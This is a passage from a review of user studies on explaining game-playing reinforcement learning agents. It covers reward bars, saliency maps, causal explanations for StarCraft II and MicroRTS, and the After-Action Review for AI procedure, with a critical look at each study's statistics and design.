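| Group | Fast and Furious: speed over lane changes | Pac-Man: blue ghosts over normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 18% | 12% |
| Picked scenes | 26% | 30% |
| Random scenes and bars | 44% | 20% |
| Picked scenes and bars | 55% | 31% |

In the highway case, people who saw picked scenes with bars did best, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two groups with bars overlap a lot (41% to 69%, and 34% to 54%). In the Pac-Man case, adding bars to picked scenes barely helped, and no group did better than the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three answers. These two cases are weak evidence that combining the explanations helps.

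The result for reward bars alone is much stronger, but the task suited the bars unusually well. The researchers asked about the same kinds of reward that the bars displayed, so people could often answer by finding the tallest bar. One participant wrote that "the graph clearly shows the preference for normal pills". Septon and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, the choice of scenes may have had little to add. The groups with bars also saw still images while the others saw videos, so the bars were not the only difference between the groups.

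In 4-Towers, too, the clearest gain from reward bars concerned what the agent wanted.

Reward bars worked better when paired with a different type of explanation. In the driving experiment by Amitai and colleagues, people who saw the bars together with alternative outcomes did better than people who saw only one of the two. When the researchers chose situations by how often they came up, people who saw only one did not always do better than guessing. Perhaps the combination worked because the bars show what the agent expects to gain, while the other display shows the events that would follow.

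Understanding an agent's strategy may not help people with other tasks. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) describes a study of computer-generated images that show how a game scene would have to change for the agent to act differently. The images helped people understand the strategies of different agents, but did not help them choose the right agent for a job.

### Identifying an agent's goal

In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment by Towers and colleagues, people identified an agent's goal instead of its next action. The experiment compared saliency maps with three other explanations. The goals were to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, and to lose a life as fast as possible.

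Each of the 100 participants answered four questions with each type of explanation and rated their confidence in every answer. After each set of four, they also rated how well they had understood the explanation.

| Explanation | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Average rating of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
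| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| The next action, in words | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so people learned essentially nothing about the goal from the saliency maps. For every goal, the most common answer among people who saw the maps was wrong. For example, when the agent's goal was to lose a life, they most often thought it was to eat dots.

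The maps came from a method called SARFA, which highlights the parts of the picture that most affect the chosen action in particular. *Explain Your Move* (2019), which introduced SARFA, reports that people in a chess study found its maps easier to interpret than earlier ones. That is compatible with the poor result in Ms. Pac-Man, because a map may clearly show which pieces matter for one move without showing what the agent is trying to achieve over a whole game.

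The reward forecast did better, but mainly because of one goal. Only the agent whose goal was to lose a life had negative forecasts, so people could recognise it from the minus sign, and they got about half of those questions right. For the other three goals, they did little better than guessing. The forecast added all the rewards together instead of splitting them by type, so this result is weak evidence about reward bars.

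People's confidence was a reasonable guide to their accuracy only when the explanations were videos. When the explanation described the next action in words, people who were very confident were right less often (20.8%) than people who were unconfident (28.6%). With saliency maps, people were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, but only 24% of those were right.

People's opinions of the explanations were just as unreliable. They felt they understood the one-sentence descriptions of the next action almost as well as the videos, although their accuracy was 24 percentage points lower with the descriptions. They gave the reward forecast the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding, even though their accuracy with it was the second highest. Other researchers found similar mismatches. In the highway experiment, reward bars improved people's answers but not their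 confidence or satisfaction. Participants in the *GANterfactual-RL* study were dissatisfied with the images that had helped them.

Towers and colleagues list several weaknesses of their survey. It asked only four questions per explanation, some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and there were no attention checks after the introductory questions. The agents also made mistakes, which could have hidden their goals. Without a group that saw no explanation, it is hard to tell how much people could have learned from the game picture alone.

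### Partial credit for predictions

A more recent Ms. Pac-Man study, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), went back to asking about single actions. It gave 50 people a decision tree that imitates an agent, along with the numbers to put into it, and asked them four questions about which action it would choose. The numbers came from a neural network's processing of the screen and had no clear meaning in the game. A person could therefore get every answer right by following the branches, without learning anything about how the agent plays. All the participants had the tree, so the study cannot show whether it helped.

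Most prediction tasks also score answers only as right or wrong, so a near miss gets no credit, as in 4-Towers. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, argue that this discards too much information, especially when there are many possible actions. Exact answers then become so rare that nearly everyone scores zero, and researchers cannot tell the groups apart even if one consistently comes closer.

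The agent's own estimates offer a way to give partial credit. If the agent takes action $\hat a$ and a participant predicts action $a$, the *loss in value* is

$$L_V=V(\hat a)-V(a),$$

where $V$ is the agent's estimate for an action. The *loss in rank* is the number of places between the two actions when the agent's estimates are sorted from best to worst. A correct prediction loses nothing on either measure.

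At the first decision point in 4-Towers, the agent's Q-values for the four quadrants were 31, −28, −284 and −313. The possible scores were therefore:

| Participant's prediction | Q-value | Right-or-wrong score | Loss in rank | Loss in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's first choice | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Its second choice | −28 | 0 | 1 | 31 − (−28) = 59 |
| Its third choice | −284 | 0 | 2 | 31 − (−284) = 315 |
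| Its last choice | −313 | 0 | 3 | 31 − (−313) = 344 |

Right-or-wrong scoring gives the last three predictions the same score. Loss in rank puts them in order but spaces them evenly. Loss in value shows that the step from the second choice to the third is by far the largest. Someone who predicted the second choice had at least avoided the two actions that the agent rated as terrible.

When researchers add up loss in value over many decisions, one bad miss can outweigh several near misses. Loss in rank avoids this problem and works even when the agent's values have no obvious meaning. Both measures require an agent that assigns a value to the actions people might name, and some agents don't.

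Koujalgi and colleagues applied both measures to the 4-Towers data. They added up each person's losses over the 14 decisions and found no significant difference between the four groups in rank (p = 0.59) or value (p = 0.87). This fills a gap in the original papers and makes it less likely that right-or-wrong scoring had hidden a large benefit from the explanations. The explanations could still have helped at some decisions and hurt at others, with the effects cancelling out in the total.

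The researchers also ran a new experiment in which 86 people watched an agent play four-in-a-row on a board of 36 squares. Three displays showed the agent's score for each square, one as a chart over time, one on the board itself and one as a list sorted from best to worst. Each of eight groups saw a different combination of these displays, from none to all three. After watching three games, everyone predicted four of the agent's moves.

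The numbers of people who got the four predictions exactly right were 10, 3, 3 and 80. On the second prediction, only three people named the correct square, but 62% named another square that the agent ranked among its top four. With partial credit, these near misses count, but the scores still do little to separate the groups because so many people gave the same answer.

Scoring predictions as right or wrong showed no significant differences between the groups. Scoring them by loss in rank showed one, in the first prediction (p = 0.042). People who saw both the scores on the board and the sorted list missed by an average of 15.4 places, hardly better than the roughly 17 expected from picking a free square at random. People who saw no scores missed by an average of 10.6.

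This difference could easily be due to chance, since each group had only about 11 members and multiplying the p-value by four to allow for the four predictions would raise it to 0.17. Two explanations seem to have overloaded people again, because those who saw only one of the two displays missed by about 7 places. But people who saw all three displays also missed by about 7, and they had the most to read.

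Koujalgi and colleagues acknowledge that their method changed little, since it raised the number of significant differences from zero to one. It still scores predictions better when there are many possible actions, but it cannot make up for small groups or for questions that nearly everyone answers the same way.

### Differences from 4-Towers

None of these experiments combined saliency maps with reward bars, so none directly tested the main 4-Towers result. In the experiments with reward bars, participants answered questions about an agent's preferences, which is closer to describing the agent than to predicting its next move. The results support the idea that the bars help people see what an agent values, but they don't show whether the bars would improve predictions in another game.

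Comparing several agents may also be easier than describing one. In the Pac-Man and highway experiments, the researchers gave the agents different rewards, so people could look for contrasts and each question had a definite answer. The 4-Towers participants watched a single agent and described it in their own words, and the researchers had to judge those descriptions with a rubric.

Explanations with the same name also differed between the studies. 4-Towers participants with reward bars saw 24 bars at each decision. Septon and colleagues showed at most 15 on the highway and only four in Pac-Man, where they left out the actions the agent had rejected. This makes it hard to compare how much effort the bars required. The saliency maps in Pac-Man highlighted areas of the screen, while 4-Towers had separate maps for properties such as size and health. The poor results in Pac-Man therefore don't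 show that the 4-Towers maps were equally uninformative.

The 4-Towers participants also had much more time. They were allowed at least 8 minutes for each decision, while half of the people in the goal-identification survey finished all 16 questions in about 14 minutes. But 4-Towers was new to everyone, whereas many people already know Pac-Man and have their own ideas about how to play it. Those ideas may help them recognise a sensible strategy, but could mislead them when an agent has an unusual goal, such as losing a life.

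## Causal explanations of StarCraft II and MicroRTS agents

Saliency maps and reward bars show what goes into a decision and what comes out, but people have to work out the purpose of the action themselves. A causal explanation states that purpose by naming the action's effect and how the effect serves the agent's goal. For example, the agent builds barracks because barracks train soldiers and soldiers destroy the enemy. Four user studies have tested such explanations, three with StarCraft II and one with MicroRTS, a much smaller real-time strategy game. Their results look better than those from 4-Towers, though some of the evidence is weak.

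### How an action influence model works

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) generate explanations from a diagram called an action influence model. Each point is a variable that describes the game, such as the number of workers. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second, but only when the agent takes the action named on the arrow.

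Their agent played a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables. It could build a supply depot (which lets a player have more units), build barracks, train soldiers called marines in the barracks, or attack. Depots and barracks affect how many units the agent has only when it trains marines, so the arrows from them to the number of units are labelled "train marine". The chains of arrows end at the rewarded variables, the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed.

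Each variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. If $S$ is the number of supply depots, $B$ the number of barracks, $A_n$ the number of the agent's units and $A_m$ the action of training a marine, the equation for units is

$$A_n=F_{A_n.A_m}(S,B).$$

The researchers drew the arrows by hand. The program then learned the equations from records of the agent's play, usually by simple linear regression.

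To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows to the rewards. In this case, more depots lead to more units, which lead to more destroyed enemies. A long chain would overwhelm the reader, so the program gives only the first variable as the immediate reason, and the rewards with the variables just before them as the goal.

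Answering a "why not" question requires a comparison. Madumal and colleagues give an example in which the agent builds a supply depot and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings.

1. The program finds the chain for the depot, which runs from depots through units to destroyed enemies.
2. It finds the chain for barracks, which runs from barracks through units to destroyed enemies.
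3. It uses the equations to estimate a situation in which barracks would have been the better choice. Everything is the same except that the agent has 3 depots.
4. It discards whatever the two situations share, which leaves only the number of depots, 1 against 3.
5. It puts the result into a sentence: building a depot is more desirable, to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

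The final sentence leaves out the numbers, so a reader learns that the agent is building more depots but not that it would switch to barracks once it had three. The switching point is the detail most useful for predicting the agent's actions.

To check that the model resembled the agent, the researchers used it to predict the agent's actions, assuming the agent would take the action that changed a variable the most. With linear regression, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 56.9% for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous movements the method handles badly.

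The equations still describe the game, not how the agent chooses its actions, and a hand-drawn diagram of a game will give sensible reasons for nearly any move. The follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges that such explanations give reasons an action would be a good idea, rather than why the agent chose it. Artosis had the same worry when he analysed AlphaStar's extra workers.

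### The 120-person study

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and split them into four groups of 30. On average, the participants rated their StarCraft II experience at 2 out of 5. The first group saw only video of the agent playing. The second also got "relevant variable" explanations, an older method that uses sentences of the form "this action is likely to increase that variable". The third got causal explanations, and the fourth got a more detailed version that broke the actions down into smaller steps.

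After some training, participants watched five 15-second clips from a 22-minute recording. After each clip, they could ask as many questions as they liked about why the agent had or hadn't taken a given action. Each answer was a sentence shown with the relevant part of the diagram.

Participants then took a test in which they watched eight new 10-second clips and, for each one, picked the agent's next action from three descriptions or chose "I don't know". Four of the clips required a causal chain that participants had already seen, but with different numbers. The other four showed new behaviour that participants could infer by combining chains.

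A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8 out of 16, about the same as the group without explanations. But the averages barely changed when the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", which means that people chose it in fewer than ten of 960 answers. The last column below uses this stricter scoring.

| Explanation | Average score (out of 16) | Correct predictions (calculated) |
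|---|---|---|
| None | 8.53 | 53% |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 56% |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 | 63% |
| Causal | 10.90 | 68% |

The groups differed significantly (p = 0.003). In pairwise comparisons, corrected for multiple testing, the causal group beat the group without explanations by 2.4 points (p = 0.006) and the relevant-variable group by about 2 (p = 0.034). The published confidence intervals imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, which gives the first difference a large effect size of roughly 0.87. The estimate of that difference is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 4.3 points, or from about a quarter of a prediction to two predictions out of eight.

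The detailed explanations did not do significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.097) or significantly worse than the shorter ones (p = 0.735), so the study doesn't show that the extra detail hurt.

The relevant-variable group is the most useful comparison because its members, like those given causal explanations, read a sentence and looked at a diagram. They did hardly better than people who saw only the video (p = 0.93), so the content of the causal explanations must have helped, not just the presence of words and a picture.

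It is less clear what people learned from that content. Most of them were not StarCraft players. Someone who reads that depots and barracks make a bigger army possible, and that the army is for attacking, has learned how StarCraft works, which would help predict any competent player, human or machine. People may well have learned the game from the explanations but little about this particular agent. One could test this by explaining an agent with a strange habit, such as building far too many depots, and seeing whether people come to expect it. The scores did not correlate with StarCraft experience (p = 0.45), which is some evidence that people learned more than the basics of the game, but Madumal and colleagues suggest there was no correlation because their scenario differed from the standard game.

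The researchers also excluded people who rushed or gave gibberish reasons for their predictions. This is normal in online studies, but they do not report how many people they excluded from each group. If one kind of explanation led to more exclusions than another, the groups would no longer be quite comparable.

Participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The causal explanations scored about 0.9 higher than the relevant-variable ones for completeness (p = 0.012), 1.0 higher for sufficient detail (p = 0.002) and 0.7 higher for satisfaction (p = 0.029). Ratings of how well people felt they understood differed by only 0.4, which was not significant (p = 0.316). People predicted better with the causal explanations without feeling that they understood much better, which is the reverse of the usual mismatch.

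The researchers had also expected that people who understood the agent would trust it more. None of the four trust ratings (confident, predictable, reliable and safe) differed significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take longer to build, or that their agent "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the second explanation is right, it is good that trust did not rise.

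### Explanations that look ahead

In the follow-up, the researchers first studied how people explain an agent's behaviour themselves. Thirty people watched the StarCraft II agent, ten with no explanations, ten with relevant-variable explanations and ten with causal ones. In each of eight rounds, they predicted the agent's next action and then explained its behaviour in their own words. The researchers sorted the resulting 240 explanations by the ideas they contained.

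People mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game most often. References to time were the third most common, especially references to what the agent would do later. One participant wrote that the AI wanted barracks "so that it can then train soldiers to engage in attacks". People also mentioned causes often, even when they had seen no causal explanations.

Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water on the road, which enables ice to form, and the ice causes an accident. In the participant's example, barracks enable training, and the trained soldiers carry out attacks. In the follow-up, the *distal* action is the later action that depends most on the present one.

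People may have written about the future because they had just predicted the agent's next move. Both tasks were on the same page, and some of the explanations look like more predictions ("It will keep attacking while it has the advantage"). A group that explained moves without predicting anything would have been a better guide to how people naturally talk. But the examples show people linking one action to the next, which the original causal explanations didn't do.

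The new method has three parts. The first is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the game, which the program trains to imitate the agent. The tree has only as many endpoints as the agent has actions, which keeps it readable. The second is the old hand-drawn diagram, which the program uses to discard any variable in the tree with no causal connection to the action. The third is a neural network that learns from sequences of past play to predict which later action the current one leads up to.

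If the agent trains a marine and someone asks why it didn't build barracks, the old method's explanation is that training a marine gives the agent more units, with the goal of destroying the enemy. The new method's explanation adds that the agent has fewer than the 18 units it is aiming for, and that training marines will enable it to attack. The unit threshold and the next step are both useful for predicting what the agent will do.

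The tree learns from what the agent did, so it also addresses the complaint that the old explanations described the game instead of the agent. It predicted the StarCraft II agent's actions 97.4% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the best of the old equations, and was also more accurate in all five other test environments. But it still only imitates the agent, which may arrive at the same action through a different process.

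The researchers tested the new explanations on 90 people. Each person saw three scenarios, each with a different kind of explanation (none, causal or distal), so that 30 people saw each combination of scenario and explanation. In the first scenario the agent fought an enemy, as in the earlier study. In the second it rescued a missing unit by air. In the third it worked with the participant to put up a series of buildings that finally produced an "elite" unit. For each scenario, people answered four questions by choosing one of three possible actions or "I don't know".

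| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations did better than no explanation in every scenario (p ≤ 0.001). They did significantly better than the older causal explanations only when people built together with the agent (p < 0.001), and not in the fighting (p = 0.297) or rescue (p = 0.095) scenarios.

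The table also includes new results for the older method, causal explanations. In the fighting scenario, they raised accuracy by 15 percentage points, the same gain as in the 120-person study. The gain was significant in a test that treats all the answers as independent (p = 0.019), although each person gave four of them. It just missed significance in a second test on the scores (p = 0.056). In the other two scenarios, the gain was smaller and not significant by either test. Causal explanations seem to help somewhat in the game the researchers first built them for, and perhaps less elsewhere.

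Distal explanations raised accuracy most in the building scenario, from 46% with no explanation to 81%. But participants there answered "What would you do next?" instead of predicting the agent's next action, and the correct answer was the action that best supported the agent. People who learn from an explanation what the agent is working towards almost know what to do themselves. This helps a teammate, perhaps in a more practical way than prediction would, but the higher accuracy shouldn't count as evidence that people could predict the agent better.

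Ratings followed the same pattern. In the building scenario, distal explanations received full marks for understanding in 42% of ratings, compared with 19% for causal ones, and the other three qualities showed similar gaps. In the rescue scenario, the two methods did not differ significantly on any of the four qualities. Both methods require someone to draw the diagram first, which the researchers acknowledge may be infeasible in larger games.

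### Playing with an AI helper

People usually want to understand an agent so they can decide when to rely on it. The CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning) project tested this more directly by having people play alongside an AI. The company Charles River Analytics led the project under a four-year DARPA contract worth nearly $8 million.

XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, an entry in an online collection of explainable AI software, describes a custom StarCraft II map on which a squad of marines defends a central base. The player can control the squad or hand it over to the AI. After a round, the player can read statements about the AI's choices, for example that it would have moved to location A3 if more than two enemies had been in the top half of the screen.

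To produce these statements, the researchers defined variables that a person would recognise, such as the number of enemies in part of the screen. They recorded these variables and the AI's actions over several hundred rounds and fitted a probability model to them. The program then searches for a change in the variables that would change the action the model predicts. The statements are therefore based on the AI's behaviour rather than on a diagram of how the game works, and they include the threshold that the first action influence explanations left out.

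The model predicted the AI's actions with over 99% accuracy on rounds it had not seen, but this doesn't prove that the statements are true. They are about situations that did not happen, and a model can predict ordinary play very well from variables that merely tend to accompany the real cause. When Atrey and colleagues changed the Atari games, plausible interpretations of saliency maps turned out to be wrong. The statements could be tested the same way, by putting a third enemy in the top half of the screen and seeing whether the AI goes to A3.

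*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes the experiment with people, who first played alone, then with the AI but without explanations, and then with the AI after seeing explanations. Before seeing the explanations, they held some badly wrong beliefs about how the AI behaved, even though they had just played with it. People with better mental models of the AI also worked better with it.

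The developer's own summary, Charles River Analytics' *CAMEL*, reports that participants found the explanations usable, useful and understandable, and formed a more accurate mental model of the AI. The summary also reports that they followed the AI's recommendations where it performed well but not where it performed poorly, and that their game scores improved.

Practice could explain at least the last of these. Everyone played the round with explanations last, after two stages of getting used to the map and one of getting used to the AI. People generally improve at a new game over three stages even without explanations. To rule out practice, the researchers would need a control group that played the same number of rounds but saw no explanation, or only a replay.

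Practice at StarCraft is less likely to account for the third result, because getting better at moving marines doesn't teach anyone when the AI is wrong. But playing with the AI might, since a person who has watched it lose the base twice in the same situation may stop trusting it there without reading any explanations. The link between mental models and teamwork could also have another cause, since quick learners and good players would probably do well on both.

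These accounts do not report the number of participants, any scores or any statistical tests, and the 2021 paper refers readers elsewhere for the full findings. A later publication from the project, Moody, Druce and Niehaus's *Demonstration of an Explainable AI System* (2022), presents the design, the interface and a playable version, but no experimental results. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the explanations raised scores, or how confident to be that they raised them at all.

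An earlier CAMEL study gives some reason for caution. In it, 22 people worked with an AI that detected pedestrians in images. Explanations increased their trust in the AI and their acceptance of it, but not their ability to predict what it would do. More trust is not obviously an improvement if people can't predict the AI any better. The StarCraft study examined a better question, whether people relied on the AI at the right times, and its numbers would be well worth having.

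### Eight experienced players and MicroRTS

The newest of the four studies drops the hand-drawn diagram. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) argue in *CausalXRL* that action influence models give people little information in games with many units. Such a model always has an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base, because those units can only attack, and anyone watching the game can see that.

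They used MicroRTS, in which two sides gather resources, build and fight on a 16-by-16 grid. Workers can build barracks, which produce light, heavy and ranged soldiers. The variables in the causal graph are mostly counts, such as the number of blue barracks or red heavy soldiers, and the arrows are not labelled with actions.

The program finds the arrows itself by fitting a statistical model for every pair of variables. The model predicts how one variable will change, given the current values of the others. The program then compares the prediction when the second variable is at its average with the prediction when it is one standard deviation higher and everything else stays the same. The model gives a range of plausible differences, and the program draws an arrow if more than 97.5% of them fall on the same side of zero. The program also includes elapsed game time in the model, because two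 things that both tend to happen late would otherwise look as if one caused the other.

A global graph summarises many games, while a local graph covers one moment and has a number on each arrow. In one position from the paper, blue's workers were building barracks while red was already producing a heavy soldier. The local graph had an arrow from blue barracks to blue ranged soldiers, and one with a negative number from blue ranged soldiers to red heavies. Together, these arrows suggest that blue should build barracks and train ranged soldiers to deal with the heavies. A few steps later, a blue ranged soldier killed a red heavy.

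For the user study, the researchers recruited eight people through a graduate student email list. They all had over seven years' experience with strategy games and averaged more than 1,000 hours of play. In the prediction task, they looked at a position and answered a multiple-choice question about what would happen in the next few steps. Each person answered different questions with and without the local graph.

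With the graph, they got 8 out of 8 right. Without it, they got 4 out of 8.

That high score rests on very few answers. The totals suggest that each person answered one question in each condition. In that case, four people did better with the graph, none did worse and the other four were right both times. If the graph made no difference, all four people whose results differed would do better with it by chance one time in 16, or one time in eight if we also count all four doing worse. Neither probability meets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and one wrong answer with the graph would have made the result much weaker. Zhang and colleagues say that the evidence is exploratory and that they did not design the study for statistical comparisons.

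The other problem, which a larger sample wouldn't fix, is that the two conditions differed in more than the graph. Only people without the graph could move back through earlier positions and see SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision. Perhaps the graph helped, or perhaps the people without it found the SHAP values confusing or wasted effort scrolling through old positions. An experiment with the same navigation in both conditions, and a third condition with no explanation, would separate these possibilities.

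The questions also suited the graph. One described a position where the enemy was building heavies and asked for the agent's plan. Its eight answer options were short chains like those in the graph, such as building barracks and then more ranged soldiers. Another asked which kind of friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavies, which is close to asking which arrow leaves "red heavy". A correct answer shows that a person can read the graph, but not that they would predict the agent any better after the graph was taken away.

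There is also some reason to doubt the graphs. The researchers checked how the global graph changed with stricter or looser rules for drawing arrows. Under the standard rule, it had no arrow from red barracks to red heavies, although heavies can only come from barracks in the game. Under a stricter rule, it also lost the two arrows that made blue's heavy and ranged soldiers look like alternatives. One participant, E5, at first found the same pair of arrows hard to understand in the local graph, but accepted them as showing a trade-off in production after the experimenter explained them. An experienced player can find a reason to believe a weak arrow as easily as a strong one. Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as stand-ins for the agent's behaviour, not as a record of its internal reasoning.

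Participants liked the local graphs, rating them on average 4.63 out of 5 for helping people understand the agents and between 4.00 and 4.75 on three questions about trust. Nobody rated the SHAP values on the same questions, so there are no ratings to compare these with.

### Why these results look better than those from 4-Towers

In 4-Towers, no kind of explanation reliably improved predictions. The table sets out how the later tests differed.

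| Test | What people answered | When they saw the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 4-Towers | Which object the agent would attack, out of four quadrants | After each prediction |
| StarCraft II, 120 people | Which of three actions would come next | Before all eight predictions |
| StarCraft II, 90 people | Which of three actions would come next, or which to take themselves | Before each set of four questions |
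| CAMEL | No set answers in the main task: they played alongside the AI | Before the last stage |
| MicroRTS, 8 people | Which of several plans or outcomes was right | While answering |

The answer format probably made some difference. Guessing gives 25% in 4-Towers and 33% with three actions, but that gap is small, and the comparison groups guessed too. The options themselves mattered more. Building a depot, training a marine and attacking are different kinds of action, and a rough idea of the agent's plan is often enough to choose between them. In the hardest 4-Towers decisions, people had to pick one of three similar forts. Still, Koujalgi and colleagues found no overall benefit from the explanations in 4-Towers even though they gave partial credit for near misses, so a more forgiving test would not have changed the result.

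Timing may better explain why the studies' results differ. The 4-Towers participants made their first prediction before seeing any explanation of the agent's play, and that prediction counted as much as the last. In the StarCraft II studies, participants finished learning before the test began. They could also choose their own questions, much as Anderson and colleagues later recommended, although asking more questions was not significantly associated with higher scores (p = 0.33). The MicroRTS players had the easiest task because they were given an explanation of the position they were looking at.

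The StarCraft II researchers also wrote their questions so that people could answer all eight from causal chains they had seen, half of them directly. In 4-Towers, by contrast, some decisions depended on things that no earlier explanation had made clear. It is fair to test whether people remember and apply what they were told, but a good score on such a test is weaker evidence of how they would do on whatever decision came next.

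The explanations themselves also differ. "Barracks make marines possible" is true for the whole game, while a set of reward bars applies to only one map. The causal explanation is also a single sentence, whereas participants saw the reward bars 24 at a time. If the 4-Towers participants struggled mainly to carry an explanation from one decision to the next, this probably explains much of the difference in results.

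But such a sentence is less informative about the agent for the same reason that it is easy to carry over. In the StarCraft II tests, people mostly needed to know how a sensible player behaves. The 4-Towers agent did not always play sensibly and habitually ignored enemy tanks. Someone who drew an action influence diagram from the rules of that game would have included an arrow from attacking tanks to scoring points. People who learned that diagram would have been just as wrong about the agent, but more confident. Reward bars at least gave people a chance to notice their mistake.

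Nobody has compared causal explanations with reward bars for the same agent, and only the eight-person study used anything like a saliency map. The most informative comparison would use an agent with a known quirk and have someone who hasn't seen the explanations choose the decisions used in the test.

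## After-Action Review for AI: the procedure and its first two studies

After 4-Towers, the Oregon State group suspected that a model-free agent gave people nothing coherent to understand, so it built a model-based one, which predicts the states that will follow each action and searches through them. The work on causal explanations instead kept the usual kind of agent and changed what people read about it.

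They then began to suspect a second problem. In their retrospective, Dodge and colleagues write that participants had to work out how to use the explanations while still trying to understand the agent. To spare them that work, the group devised After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), a fixed series of questions about each decision.

The retrospective places the comparison of model-free and model-based explanations before AAR/AI, but participants in the group's first two studies with the new agent all followed AAR/AI. So neither study can show how people would have done without it.

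### The Army's after-action review

Until the 1970s, umpires decided who had won a US Army training battle. They judged an assault partly by the attackers' numbers, speed and noise, and afterwards the senior umpire lectured the soldiers on their mistakes. Soldiers often resented these critiques and doubted the verdicts, according to *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999).

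In 1973, the Army introduced exercises in which soldiers wore numbered helmets and had telescopes on their rifles. To "hit" an opponent, a soldier read the number through the telescope, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller. Lasers later recorded hits more accurately. Because these better records settled the facts, soldiers could take a different approach and discuss what had happened. Army researchers modelled the discussion on the group interviews that the historian S. L. A. Marshall had held with soldiers straight after combat in the Second World War.

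In an after-action review, the leader asks open questions and the soldiers work out for themselves what happened, why, and how to do better. Early evaluations found that training programmes with these reviews were effective, but nobody tested the reviews separately from the rest of the training.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) later combined 61 studies of after-action reviews, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. On average, reviews improved training results by 0.79 standard deviations, about as much as the two explanations together improved descriptions in 4-Towers. Highly structured reviews worked better than looser ones in the military, but not in healthcare. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, adds that individuals benefit more when an expert leads the review, while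 teams do better leading their own.

These results are encouraging for AAR/AI, but they don't apply to it directly. Soldiers and doctors review their own performance to improve it, while people using AAR/AI review an agent's performance to decide when to rely on it.

### The seven steps

*Keeping It "Organized and Logical"* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) introduced After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), adapted from a medical-training version of the Army's After-Action Review. An assessor judges the agent, and a facilitator, who was a researcher in these studies, guides the session.

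| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | The facilitator explains the game, the display and the task. |
| 2. Explain the objectives | The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve. |
| 3. Review what should happen | The assessor says what should happen in the next round or rounds. |
| 4. Identify what happened | The assessor watches and describes the events. |
| 5. Examine why | The assessor suggests reasons, notes anything good, bad or interesting, and then sees the agent's explanation. |
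| 6. Learn from the decision | The assessor says what they would change and whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them. |
| 7. Learn from the whole session | The assessor fills in a final questionnaire. |

The assessor repeats steps 3 to 6, the inner loop, throughout the game. The notes go on index cards so that nobody has to rely on memory. The researchers took the categories "good", "bad" and "interesting" from professional commentators' analyses of AlphaStar.

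The 4-Towers participants already followed much of this loop, from the prediction to the question about misbehaviour, so they had part of a method, though perhaps not a good one. AAR/AI adds a stage where people explain the events themselves before they see the agent's explanation, and a question about what they would change.

### Tug-of-War

For the new agent, the group used StarCraft II's map editor to build a game called Tug-of-War. Two AI players each have one base in a top lane and another in a bottom lane. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If no base is destroyed within 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

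Each round lasts 30 seconds. Before it starts, each player receives 100 minerals, the game's money, and chooses what to buy without seeing the other's choice. Players can put buildings in only one lane per round. Every building a player owns produces one unit per round. The units automatically march towards the enemy base and fight whatever they meet.

| Unit | Price of its building | Strong against |
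|---|---|---|
| Marine | 50 | Immortals |
| Baneling | 75 | Marines |
| Immortal | 200 | Banelings |

Immortals also do heavy damage to bases. Players can save their minerals or buy up to three pylons, each of which adds 75 minerals to their income per round.

The rules are simple, but the number of choices grows quickly. Leaving pylons aside, a player with 200 minerals has 21 options, including buying nothing. With 1,000 minerals, the player has 715, and some situations offer tens of thousands.

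### How the agent looks ahead

The agent has three learned parts, which Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, describe in detail:

- The action ranker quickly scores the possible purchases so that the agent can ignore most of them.
- The transition model predicts the state one round later, given what both players buy.
- The value function estimates the agent's chance of winning from a given state.

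The agent starts with its 20 highest-ranked purchases and considers 10 enemy purchases for each, which gives 200 predicted states. From each of these it considers 5 purchases of its own and 3 of the enemy's, which gives 3,000 states two rounds ahead. The value function scores those states.

The agent then works backwards, assuming that it will always choose what is best for itself and that the enemy will choose what is worst for the agent. This method is called minimax search. If $a$ and $e$ are the two players' purchases this round, and $a'$ and $e'$ their purchases next round, the value of buying $a$ in state $s$ is

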